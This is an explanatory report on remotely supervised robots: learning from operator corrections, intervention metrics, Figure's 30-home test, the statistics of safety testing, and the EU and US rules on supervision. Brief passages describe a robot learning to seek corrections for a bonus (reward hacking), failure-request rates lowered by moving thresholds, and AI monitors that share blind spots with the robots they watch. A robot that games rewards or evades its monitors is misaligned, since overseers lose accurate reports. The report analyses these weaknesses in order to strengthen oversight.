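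Preparing for a surge costs more. If requests triple, they would keep ten operators busy full time, so the company would need at least 11 people and preferably 12. Keeping 12 on duty constantly would double the cost to $2.40 per robot-hour, and on an ordinary day they would be busy only 28 percent of the time. Training managers or other staff who can join within minutes would be cheaper. Without extra operators, the company has to park part of its fleet during a surge, which a hospital can accept only if someone else is free to carry the medicines.

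## How corrections become training data

When an operator guides a gripper back to a cup it has missed, the robot can record how to recover from its own mistake. Ordinary demonstrations contain few such recoveries, so corrections can improve a policy in ways that more demonstrations may not.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Engineers often start with behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrations. For example, a person clears tables by remote control, and the policy learns to predict the person's next movement from the current camera images. A skilled person rarely misses a cup, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do after a miss. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, explains that this leads to failure because a small mistake puts the robot in a situation slightly different from those in its data, where it is more likely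 to make a bigger one.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how fast such errors can grow. Suppose a task takes *T* decisions, and the policy makes the wrong choice in a fraction *ε* of the situations an expert would encounter. The first mistake can come at any decision, and in the worst case every later decision is wrong too, so the expected number of mistakes can reach about *ε* × *T*². At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 10 mistakes over 100 decisions and 40 over 200.

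Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), asks the expert about the situations the policy actually gets into:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task while software records every situation it encounters. The expert may control some steps in early rounds, when the policy makes many mistakes.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each recorded situation.
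4. Engineers add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best in a final test.

Under the researchers' assumptions, the extra cost then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. It is at most about *u* × *ε* × *T* plus a constant, where *T* is the number of decisions in the task, *ε* is the error rate in situations the learned policy itself encounters, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over right afterward. If a mistake adds at most three steps and the error rate is again 1 in 1,000, the part of this limit that grows is 0.3 steps for 100 decisions and 0.6 for 200.

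The guarantee requires many rounds of training and strong convexity, a mathematical property that the training loss of a large neural network generally lacks. It also helps only if the expert can recover from the robot's mistakes. An expert can regrasp a missed cup in seconds, but if the robot has broken the cup, the expert can't finish the task. In such cases *u* can grow with the length of the task, and DAgger's limit is no better than that of plain copying.

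It is hard for a person to specify exactly how a gripper should move without moving it themselves. Many later systems therefore use HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger in which a person takes over and the robot is trained on the recorded correction.

### From one correction to a new release

Suppose a table-clearing robot misses a cup and heads for the sink, and the rest of its fleet uses the same policy. The correction could pass through these stages before it helps the other robots:

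1. The operator takes control, brings the gripper back, grasps the cup and puts it in the sink.
2. Software labels each moment as controlled by the policy or by the person, and someone records whether the task succeeded.
3. Engineers filter out bad recordings, such as a correction that knocked over a second cup.
4. If the correction shows only how to recover, the operator puts the cup back and demonstrates the whole task.
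5. Engineers retrain the shared policy on the old and new data together.
6. They compare it with a frozen copy of the old policy, using cups that neither has trained on, at the site of the failure and elsewhere.
7. They test the new policy on replays of recorded situations, then release it to a few robots and extend it to the fleet if it meets set limits.
8. They keep checking other tasks for regressions, and restore the old version if one gets worse.

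*Physical AI* describes most of this cycle for a robot that opens drawers. Its system stores each takeover under the operator's name, which would let engineers trace a bad habit to its source. The extra demonstration in step 4 comes from *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026). If a robot drops an object while carrying it, a correction shows the robot how to pick the object up again, but not how to avoid dropping it. Ankile and colleagues skip the extra demonstration when the robot needs only a nudge.

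Corrections can also improve the software that detects when a robot needs help. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) describes a system that retrains both the policy and its failure predictors after each round of deployment.

Engineers need to test for regressions because retraining can make a policy worse in some respects while improving it in others. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Physical Intelligence's account, describes training a robot to assemble cardboard boxes. After the first round of retraining, the robot succeeded more often but completed fewer boxes per hour. After the second, it completed twice as many boxes per hour as it had originally. The researchers started each round from the same general-purpose policy instead of the latest version because they found this prevented the policy from drifting.

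Small tests can miss a regression. If an update raised the failure rate from 2 to 4 percent, the new policy would still have a 13 percent chance of completing 50 attempts without a failure. Some experimental systems leave no time for such tests. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a central computer sent an updated policy to 16 robots after every 50 training steps. That is reasonable in a laboratory where someone watches the robots, but a hospital would want each version to pass a test before robots use it near patients.

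### What to copy from a supervised attempt

A recording of a supervised attempt mixes good movements with bad ones, and methods differ in how they separate them.

| Method | Robot's own movements | Movements just before a takeover | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy human segments only | Ignored | Ignored | Copied |
| Weight by timing | Copied | Given little weight | Given extra weight |
| Learn a value function | Judged by their results | Judged by their results | Treated as good, or judged by their results |

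Copying only the human segments is the simplest method, but it ignores everything the robot did well by itself. However, when Ankile and colleagues also trained their policy on the robot's successes, it succeeded less often. They therefore used the robot's own attempts only to train a separate program that chooses among the policy's proposed movements.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, use the timing of takeovers instead. Their system, Sirius, sorts recordings into demonstrations, robot movements, corrections and the moments just before a takeover. It gives the moments before a takeover little weight because the operator evidently thought the robot was about to fail. For the missed cup, the policy would learn much from the second grasp and little from the robot's movement toward the sink without the cup.

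Sirius achieved success rates 8 percent higher than the best earlier methods on two simulated tasks and 27 percent higher on two physical ones. It performed at least as well with 15 percent of the data as with all of it, which matters for a fleet that records all day. Its weakness is that if the operator is slow to take over, the original mistake may fall outside the period that Sirius marks as bad, and the policy copies it.

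A value function is a learned program that estimates how well an attempt is going. A drop in its estimate can reveal a mistake even if nobody intervened, so it doesn't rely on the operator's timing. It must be trained on failures as well as successes. Liu and colleagues found that value-based methods struggled on their data, in which operators had rescued every attempt.

### RECAP

Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, trains a value function on successes, failures and corrections. After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. The value function learns to predict the number of steps left until success, written as a negative number, and gives a very low value if it predicts failure.

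The software then calculates each movement's advantage, which measures whether the robot got closer to success than expected. If the value function predicts 300 remaining steps, and 50 steps later predicts 280, the advantage is 300 − 280 − 50 = −30, so the robot has fallen 30 steps behind. If the second prediction were 220, the advantage would be +30. This helps trace a failure to its cause. A robot may struggle to insert an espresso machine's coffee holder because it gripped the holder at the wrong angle. With a good value function, the predicted number of remaining steps would rise when the robot gripped the holder.

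RECAP keeps bad movements in the training data but labels them. During training, the policy receives the text "Advantage: positive" with movements whose estimated advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" with the rest. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that went with that label in training. The software labels every human correction as positive, whatever the value function estimates.

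The researchers tested RECAP on laundry, coffee and boxes.

| Task | Time limit | New data for training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 attempts per round on four robots, without corrections | 50 percent more items per hour after two rounds |
| Folding varied laundry, scored on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Attempts and corrections | Output more than doubled, failures about halved |
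| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Attempts and corrections | Output more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assembling and labeling a box | 600 seconds | 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections per round | Output doubled after two rounds |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 200 seconds | 600 attempts per round, without corrections | 97 percent success after two rounds |

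The most informative baseline was a policy with the same general training and task demonstrations but no practice on the robot. The gains over this baseline in the table come from practice and corrections together. The researchers also tried two standard reinforcement learning methods on the same T-shirt data, and both produced far fewer folded items per hour. Success rates exceeded 90 percent on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

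The results show the effect of practice more clearly than the effect of corrections. Performance on both T-shirt tasks improved without any corrections, and the main results don't compare box assembly with and without them. Amin and colleagues expect corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, because a takeover disrupts the robot's work and even an expert can't easily improve its speed or other fine details. People still had to label results, intervene and reset the scene.

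Wang and colleagues compared several methods on four jobs that take three to five minutes, such as brewing tea and packing shoes. On a scale from 0 to 1, copying demonstrations scored 0.68, HG-DAgger 0.73, RECAP 0.77 and their own value-based method 0.91. Each method that learned on the robots had four hours, or about 60 robot-hours across the fleet. They had to adapt RECAP to learn several tasks at once, so its inventors might have achieved a different score. The ranking still suggests that learning from results helps more than copying corrections alone, especially in long tasks.

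### Results from working robots

The strongest 2026 evidence from commercial work comes from Weave, which makes the laundry-folding Isaac robots. In Physical Intelligence (2026), Weave reports on robots that use Physical Intelligence's policies, including one in a San Francisco laundromat. Adding Weave's own data to the policy's general training halved interventions per full load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42 percent.

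The test compared two versions of the same model, one with Weave's data and one without, which isolates the effect of the data better than comparing an old robot with a new one would. But it doesn't show how interventions changed from month to month, and Weave's data include more than corrections. Weave also doesn't report how many loads it compared, and both companies benefit from a good result.

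Laboratory studies come closer to showing how the need for human help changes over time. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the share of each attempt under human control fell to near zero as robots learned five manipulation tasks. In *ARMADA* (2025), the intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, partly because ARMADA used more human help in the first round. Repeating a few tasks in a laboratory is also easier than folding whatever customers bring in.

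### When operators correct badly or disagree

RECAP treats every correction as good, which assumes skilled operators. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They usually took over after the robot's progress had stalled for a while, not at the moment of a bad movement. Their corrections were worse than their demonstrations and didn't consistently bring the robot closer to success.

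The fully trained policies also often solved the task differently from the operator, such as by grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore treat a correction as a suggestion. The robot receives a bonus for trying the operator's movement but keeps using the movement only if it leads to success. The researchers leave the bonus out of the value function's estimates of future rewards, because otherwise the robot would learn to get into trouble so that it would be corrected and earn more bonuses. Their method's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of competing methods.

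Two good operators can also give the policy contradictory examples. Datta and colleagues showed this in a simulated maze with an obstacle that the robot could pass above or below. A policy that averaged 100 demonstrations of both routes headed for the middle and failed in all 100 trials. A policy that could represent both routes got past the obstacle, but simulated wind then pushed the robot into unfamiliar positions, and this policy also failed every time. Only the policy that could represent both routes and had learned from corrections succeeded, and it did so in all 100 trials.

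The interventions that best train a robot may not suit the customer it is serving. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned. It recommends guiding the first three to five attempts completely, then letting the robot explore after a serious mistake until time runs out. A person steps in again only after five failures in a row, which an operator in a hospital can't allow for the sake of training.

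### What the recordings leave out

A correction from one home may be wrong in another. An operator may teach a robot to put cups in the sink because one family washes them by hand, while the next family wants them in the dishwasher. If the shared policy learns the first family's rule, it gets worse for the second. Engineers can label such corrections as household preferences and keep them out of the shared policy, but someone has to recognize which corrections are preferences. Testing at other sites, as *Physical AI* recommends, would catch such a rule only if the test homes include a family with different habits.

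Privacy rules create gaps in the data. If a household doesn't allow cameras in its bathroom, the company can't collect corrections that would teach a robot about wet floors and glass shelves. Restrictions on recording patients cause the same problem in hospitals. Companies can recreate some of these situations with actors in a test room, but they may not know which problems to recreate if nobody recorded them.

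As a robot improves, its remaining failures also take longer to find. Suppose engineers want 20 examples of each kind of failure. If a failure occurs once every 10 robot-hours, collecting 20 examples takes 200 robot-hours. If it occurs once every 10,000, collecting them takes 200,000 robot-hours, or 250 days for 100 robots working eight hours a day. Many kinds of failure will be this rare if robots in homes face a heavy tail like the one Koopman describes for cars.

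Operators can spend less time collecting corrections if they start attempts from positions where the robot often fails. Ankile and colleagues found that one policy succeeded 86 percent of the time, but 95 percent of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions. If all starting positions are equally common, the policy failed in about 53 percent of attempts from that quarter and in less than 1 percent from the rest. An operator who chose starting positions at random would spend most of the time watching successful attempts.

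The Mulligan method starts part of each round from positions where the robot has just failed and the rest from positions it has tried least. Combined with a value function, it raised final success rates on three physical tasks by 10 to 34 percentage points over HG-DAgger. This works when an operator can put the objects back, but it is harder to recreate a failure that depended on a cat, a visitor and low sunlight together.

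Larger fleets encounter rare failures sooner. *SOP* (2026) reports that performance improved almost in proportion to the number of robots sharing their experience. Robots may also learn to recover from some failures without new corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots that share one policy. When a robot fails, software takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the attempt ended and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trains more often on what the robots did next in those successful attempts.

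On a phone-packaging task, this raised success from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, so the improvement carried over to other machines, though not necessarily to other buildings. The policy had already learned from demonstrations and corrections, and people still labeled results and reset the scene. The method also works only if at least one robot has succeeded in a similar situation. If every robot in the fleet fails to grasp a transparent cup, a person still has to show them how.

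### Video, simulation and world models

Some researchers expect most robot training data to come from sources other than remote control. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) points out that robotics has no equivalent of the huge stock of text that made language models possible. Remote control produces data that match the robot's abilities, but each hour of data requires a robot and a person. Potter also believes that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

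Videos of people doing chores are far cheaper to collect than corrections from remote operators. Physical Intelligence has been studying how its models become able to learn robot tasks from such videos as they grow. Robots can also practice a task thousands of times in a simulator without breaking anything. A world model, a program that has learned to predict what will happen after a movement, could offer similar practice without engineers building each scene by hand.

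A video of a person clearing a table has the same weakness as a demonstration, because the person doesn't make the robot's mistakes. It also doesn't record the forces on the person's fingers. A policy can make its own mistakes in a simulator or a world model, but only in situations that the program reproduces correctly. In *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This*, Sood (2026) uses eight years of data from the robot maker Burro to argue that working robots meet conditions no simulation predicted, such as sensor interference and changing greenhouses. Burro's experience is a reason to keep collecting field data, but it doesn't establish how much of that data must be corrections.

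Corrections will almost certainly be a small share of the data, measured in hours. Ultra, a warehouse robot company that also uses Physical Intelligence's models, reports a full shift at 96.4 percent autonomy. If that figure refers to time, the robot worked alone for about 27 hours for every hour of human control. Physical Intelligence expects that robots' own experience could become the largest source of data, with corrections refining how they do a task. The important disagreement is therefore over whether corrections would still improve a policy trained on the cheaper sources.

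Current results only partly answer this. Weave's comparison indicates that data from working robots can help a policy that already has extensive general training. It doesn't test whether spending the same money on human video would have helped as much. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, robots with and without a world model both eventually needed almost no help, so in that test the world model could at most have changed how quickly they reached that point.

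Engineers could test the value of corrections directly by training copies of one policy on corrections, human video or simulated practice, spending the same amount on each. They would then count interventions per task in homes that supplied none of the data. If corrections still reduced interventions the most after the general training data had grown tenfold, companies would have a strong reason to keep collecting them. If the advantage disappeared, operators would still need to rescue robots, but recordings of their work would have little value for training.

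## When supervision can be reduced or removed

A robot can stop needing help with its work long before it is safe to leave unwatched. A laundry-folding robot that spoils one shirt in ten needs help often, but nobody gets hurt if the help comes late. A robot that steadies patients as they stand up may succeed 999 times in 1,000 and still need a person watching, because one failure could break a patient's hip. A robot that needed neither help nor watching might still keep its supervisor because the law requires, or a customer wants, someone to be responsible for it.

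Aurora, the driverless truck company, requires its trucks to stay safe even if no remote specialist ever answers their requests for help, according to Interiano. If the trucks meet that requirement, Aurora needs its specialists to keep freight moving but not to prevent crashes. A maker of hospital robots could set the same requirement and test it by leaving some requests unanswered. A cart would fail the test if it stayed in a fire door instead of waiting by the wall.

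### How far the need for help has fallen

Waymo expects its cars' requests for help per mile to keep falling, but its letter gives no figure for the decline so far. A lower rate also doesn't mean that the company needs fewer people to answer them. If requests per mile halve while the fleet drives four times as far, total requests double.

A company can lower the rate of help requests without improving the robot, by changing when it requests help. If Waymo dropped the requests that its cars send when they could confidently proceed, the cars would look more independent. An engineer could also raise the threshold of a table-clearing robot's failure detector, but the robot would then break more cups as it requested help less often. A falling request rate is good news only if failures haven't risen, so a company that wants credit for it has to publish its failure rate too.

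Interactions about stationary obstacles fell from 90 to 6 percent of Motional's total, but this doesn't show whether the total itself fell. Suppose the company had 1,000 interactions in some period of 2022, 900 of them about obstacles. If the other 100 stayed constant, the total would now be about 106, a fall of almost 90 percent. If the other kinds grew to 940, the total would still be 1,000.

Indoor robots have even less of a public record, and Weave's laundry test doesn't show a trend over time. Outsiders mostly see videos, which are poor evidence. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) explains that a clip may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene the makers arranged to suit the robot. Often it isn't clear whether a person is controlling the robot. For Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), reporters checked ten videos from six robot makers. Three videos,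 all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting by itself. One had partial labels, five had no statement, and the reporters could not check the last.

### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure has also published the most informative test of a household robot so far. In September 2026, its chief executive announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new model, Helix 2.5, without collecting any training data there (Adcock, 2026).

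Figure first trained the model on Index, its collection of recordings of people's everyday activity. More than 90,000 people contribute to Index each week, according to Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026). Engineers then trained a separate policy for each of three chores, using data collected outside the test homes, and froze it. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) reports that the toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, and that people scattered them again before each attempt. Partly completed chores received no credit.

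| Chore | What counted as success | With Index training | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Total | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

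The jump from 8 to 56 percent compares two policies that differ only in whether they started from Index. It is good evidence for that kind of training, but it doesn't show how fast robots improve from year to year. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds a comparison that comes closer to showing this. Figure's previous model needed data from the place where it would work. Helix 2.5 matched that model's single-site success rate across 30 new homes, with half as much task data. This matters more for supervision than the jump to 56 percent, because a robot that needs new data in every home also needs a person there to collect it.

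A household that gave such a robot three chores a day would still have to finish or rescue 1.3 of them on average. If the robot's chance of success is the same for each toy, finishing 14 toys 40 percent of the time implies that it handles about 94 percent of toys correctly. To finish the whole room 99 percent of the time, it would have to fail with only one toy in about 1,400, nearly 90 times less often than it does now. The chance of at least one failure grows with the number of toys, and a remote operator who fixes one dropped toy can turn a failed attempt into a finished room.

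The test reveals little about safety. If a person had to step in to prevent harm, Figure stopped the attempt and counted it as a failure. This strict rule keeps rescues from inflating the success rate, but the 183 failures therefore combine dangerous moments with harmless ones, such as leaving toys under a sofa. Adcock posted four hours of video from the homes, an average of 34 seconds for each of the 420 attempts, so unless Figure sped it up heavily, it shows only a selection. Token Runner quotes Figure as writing, "The point is not that general humanoid robotics is solved."

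### How much testing it takes to show that a robot is safe

Suppose a robot causes a serious failure, such as an injury, in a fraction *p* of its tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no serious failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is about 3/*n*, that chance is 5 percent. So after *n* tasks without a serious failure, engineers can put a 95 percent upper limit on the rate:

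upper limit ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a robot fails seriously in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, a company needs 300,000 tasks with no serious failure. A hundred robots each doing 20 tasks a day would take 150 days, or longer if any of them failed seriously.

| Serious failures during the test | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | Days for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 237 |
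| 2 | 630,000 | 315 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 388 |

The company has to set the length of the test in advance. If it extends the test after each accident until the results look good, the limit is no longer valid.

Whether one serious failure in 100,000 tasks is good enough depends on the size of the fleet. A single robot doing 20 tasks a day would have a serious failure about once in 14 years, which a family might accept. A fleet of 100 would have one every 50 days, and a fleet of 10,000 would have two a day, which would bring the maker regular press coverage. The rate also counts all tasks equally. Carrying towels past an empty bed counts the same as carrying soup past a toddler, so a company would need separate totals for the tasks that can hurt someone.

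Assuming that deliveries are independent favors the company. Three hundred thousand deliveries along the same ten corridors provide little evidence about how the robots would perform in another corridor, and a fault that appears only during a fire alarm may not show up at all. Robots that run the same policy also have the same weaknesses. Testing in many buildings is therefore more informative than testing for longer in one.

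A harder problem is that people usually supervise the robots during the test. Operators may have prevented accidents, so a perfect record doesn't show that the robots would be safe without them. Before removing the operators, the company has to estimate what would have happened without each intervention. Suppose there were no injuries in 300,000 tasks, but operators stopped an arm 30 times when it came close to a person. Engineers replay those 30 cases in a simulator and conclude that three would have ended in injury. The upper limit on the unsupervised robot's injury rate is then about 1 in 39,000 tasks, not 1 in 100,000, and even that assumes the simulator correctly predicted how the person would have moved.

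Some failures are never recorded, such as when a robot leaves medicine on the wrong ward and logs it as delivered. Before relying on a record with no serious failures, a hospital should check a random sample of completed tasks by hand, since such errors would set off no alarm.

### What a software update does to the evidence

All of this evidence applies to one version of the software. If a company with 100 robots updates them every 30 days, the robots complete 60,000 tasks on each version. If there are no serious failures, that supports a limit of one serious failure per 20,000 tasks. To support a limit of one per 100,000, the company would need 500 robots, and it would have enough evidence only when the version was about to be replaced.

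A company need not discard all its old evidence after a small update. Engineers can run both versions on recorded situations and see where their actions differ. If the versions agree in 99 percent of cases, the old record still provides some evidence about those cases. But the company has no record for the other 1 percent, and a slightly different movement can lead the robot into positions that neither version has encountered. Retraining a shared policy on corrections, as in RECAP, changes its behavior everywhere at least a little, so engineers may not be able to call any part of the policy unchanged.

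A better arrangement is to put the main safety functions in a separate program that rarely changes. This program might limit the arm's speed and force near people and stop the wheels when a scanner detects a foot. The company can then collect evidence about the program for years, even if the robot's learned policy changes every week. This arrangement works only for dangers that a simple program can recognize. A force limit, for example, would not stop a robot from giving a patient someone else's pills.

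The size of the burden is a reason to remove supervision gradually. A hospital could let carts travel unwatched at night along corridors where they have a long record, while a person still approves every trip into a patient's room. It could stop continuous monitoring first and keep an operator on call. If something goes wrong, the change affects only a few tasks and is easy to reverse. Restoring supervision is much harder once the company has dismissed operators and those who remain are out of practice.

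### Letting software supervise first

A company can reduce human supervision without removing it by having another AI system answer the robot's requests first and pass on to a person only those it can't settle.

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project from Stanford and Caltech, used a general-purpose model to do work that a remote assistant might otherwise do. The model, OpenAI's GPT Astra, works with both images and text. It controlled a Unitree humanoid by choosing among ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, and Astra used the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. When a person then asked for some medicine that was out of sight, the system used its stored images to find the right drawer, opened it with one hand and brought the medicine. When a skill failed, Astra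 received the result and could choose what to try next.

Those decisions are much like the ones operators make in remote assistance. The demonstrations cover only two tasks in one kitchen, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it does. Astra is also the robot's planner, so it can't serve as an independent check on the robot. If it mistakes one bottle for another, it will fetch the wrong bottle and treat the task as complete.

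A separate monitor would catch some of these mistakes. Sentinel, the failure detector that uses a vision-language model, is an early version. A monitor helps less if it fails at the same moments as the robot. Suppose the robot makes a serious mistake in 1 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses 10 percent of mistakes. If the two fail independently, one mistake in 10,000 tasks goes unnoticed. Now suppose a fifth of the robot's mistakes come from scenes that both misread, such as one with a glass cup that neither detects. The monitor misses all of those and 10 percent of the rest, or 28 percent in total, so one mistake in about 3,600 tasks goes unnoticed. Most of these come from the scenes that both misread, so improving the monitor on other scenes helps little.

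A robot and its monitor are more likely to share blind spots if they are built on the same model or trained on the same videos. Adding a different kind of sensor protects against this better than having a second model check the same camera feed. A scale in the tray detects a missing cup even when the cameras can't pick up glass, and a barcode identifies a medicine bottle that two vision models might both get wrong.

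To prove that a monitor works, engineers have to test it on failures. It must detect about 300 in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 percent. A robot that fails once in 1,000 tasks would take about 300,000 tasks to fail that often, so in practice engineers would have to stage most of the failures, for example by hiding a cup or blocking a door. The usual weakness of staged tests is that they include only failures somebody thought of.

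An AI system could still save operators a lot of work. If 100 requests arrive in an hour and the system settles 80, operators have 20 left. But if 2 percent of its answers are wrong, it makes 1.6 errors an hour that no person sees. Someone who checked a random 5 percent of its answers would find one of these errors about every 12 or 13 hours, which is enough to notice if the system was getting worse but not to prevent harm. The remaining 20 requests would also be the hardest, and operators would have less practice at handling requests.

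In homes, an AI supervisor that runs on the robot protects privacy, because no stranger has to look into the bedroom. If the AI runs in a data center instead, the images still leave the house, and the owner has to trust one more company.

### What the law requires

Most rules about remote supervision apply to vehicles on public roads. The important exceptions come from the European Union.

| Law | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | Indoor robots |
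|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | A way for a remote person to receive alerts and stop an autonomous mobile machine | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Many in hospitals and schools, fewer in homes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk AI | Later dates, in 2027 and 2028 | Some |
| California's vehicle rules | Trained remote staff and a communication link | In force | No |
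| Germany's road traffic law | A technical supervisor for each driverless vehicle | In force | No |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | A licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge on board | Full system planned for late 2027 | No |
| Markey's bill | Standards for operators' location, delay, qualifications and reporting | Announced in March 2026 | No |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to a law on supervising hospital robots. It requires autonomous mobile machines, "where relevant", to have a supervisory function, which it defines as remote supervision that need not be continuous. The function must give the supervisor an accurate view of what the machine is doing and warn of present or approaching danger. The only actions the supervisor may take through it are starting the machine, stopping it or moving it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate unless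 the function is active.

For a hospital cart, this means that the maker can't remove the connection to a supervisor just because the cart seems reliable. The regulation doesn't fix how many carts one person may supervise or how quickly that person must respond, so a company could still reduce its staff a great deal. The rules for homes are less clear. The regulation excludes household appliances that other EU product laws already cover, and the maker of a robot that folds laundry could argue that it sells a household appliance. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that exclusion to cover a humanoid that weighs as much as an adult.

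Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, guard against automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't require anyone to sit in a control room. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. The agreement also appears to leave machinery mostly to the Machinery Regulation. If so, Article 14 would apply to indoor robots mainly when they are medical devices or serve one of the listed uses, such as grading pupils.

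California regulates the remote staff of driverless cars through its permits. Zoox cites the state's training requirements for these staff in its letter, and Nuro writes in its own that the motor vehicle department reviews Nuro's California-based assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Since July 2026, state law has also required companies to keep an emergency phone line and to let emergency workers beside a car talk to a remote operator. Zoox also operates under a federal exemption that permits its remote guidance and requires training and reporting for it.

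German law has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles since 2021. The supervisor must be a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve maneuvers it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. A separate regulation has allowed remote driving in approved areas since December 2025, as a five-year trial. Britain's 2024 act puts the duty on a licensed company instead of a named individual. Both countries' laws assume that someone still oversees a driverless car, even if that person rarely acts.

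Senator Markey wants similar duties across the United States. In March 2026, his office announced that he would soon introduce a bill and listed its topics, but did not include the bill's text (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The reporting requirement could matter most, since it might force companies to disclose the intervention rates they refused to give him. The bill would cover only cars. In most of the United States, a company that sells home robots can decide for itself whether anyone supervises them.

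A robot maker remains liable if its robots hurt someone, so it has a reason to keep a supervisor even when no rule requires one. In the EU, new liability rules for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026 treat software as a product and can hold a maker responsible for a defect introduced by an update. Customers can also require supervision. A hospital, for example, may write a staffed phone line into its contract even if the robots hardly ever need it, just as it keeps an electrician on call.

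### Forecasts

Robot makers expect to need operators for only a few more years. Koch expects to phase them out at Tau in 2028 or 2029. Such dates have slipped before. Token Runner reports that in October 2025 Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, wrote that the company hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot in 2026". He declined to promise full autonomy. A year later, journalists still described 1X's robot, NEO, as working under an operator in a headset, although 1X's website, according to Token Runner, describes it as autonomous by default.

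According to CBS News, the experts it consulted think wider adoption of humanoids will take "years". Berkeley professor Ken Goldberg expects useful humanoids in ordinary homes in about a decade, mainly because of a shortage of training data. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), he writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and that there is no comparable body of data for robots.

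Figure is betting that it can close this gap. According to Fox, Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or 2,100 years every year. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of experience would take 48 years. If the pace doubled every year, it would take less than six. But text and video aren't equivalent, and nobody knows how many years of human video a robot needs. Figure found that performance rose steadily as it added more of Index, which is the best argument for the shorter forecasts. It has committed $3.5 billion to computing for the next stage, but much of that capacity won't start to arrive until the second half of 2027.

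Small differences in the assumed rate of progress explain much of the disagreement. Helix 2.5 failed in 44 percent of its attempts. Its failure rate would reach 1 percent in about five and a half years if it halved every year, or in about 20 months if it fell tenfold every year. Neither rate of improvement comes from a measured trend, because no company has published the same test on the same kind of homes two years running. Repeating Figure's 30-home test in new homes, with safety interventions counted separately, would do more to settle the question than another forecast.

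The makers' dates also concern finishing chores, and making the robots safe without supervision may take longer. The chief executive of Zeroth, another home robot company, told The Verge in January 2026 that remote operation in the home will be necessary for safety, according to Token Runner. If so, a household robot could still need a remote operator for emergencies years after it can do the laundry alone.
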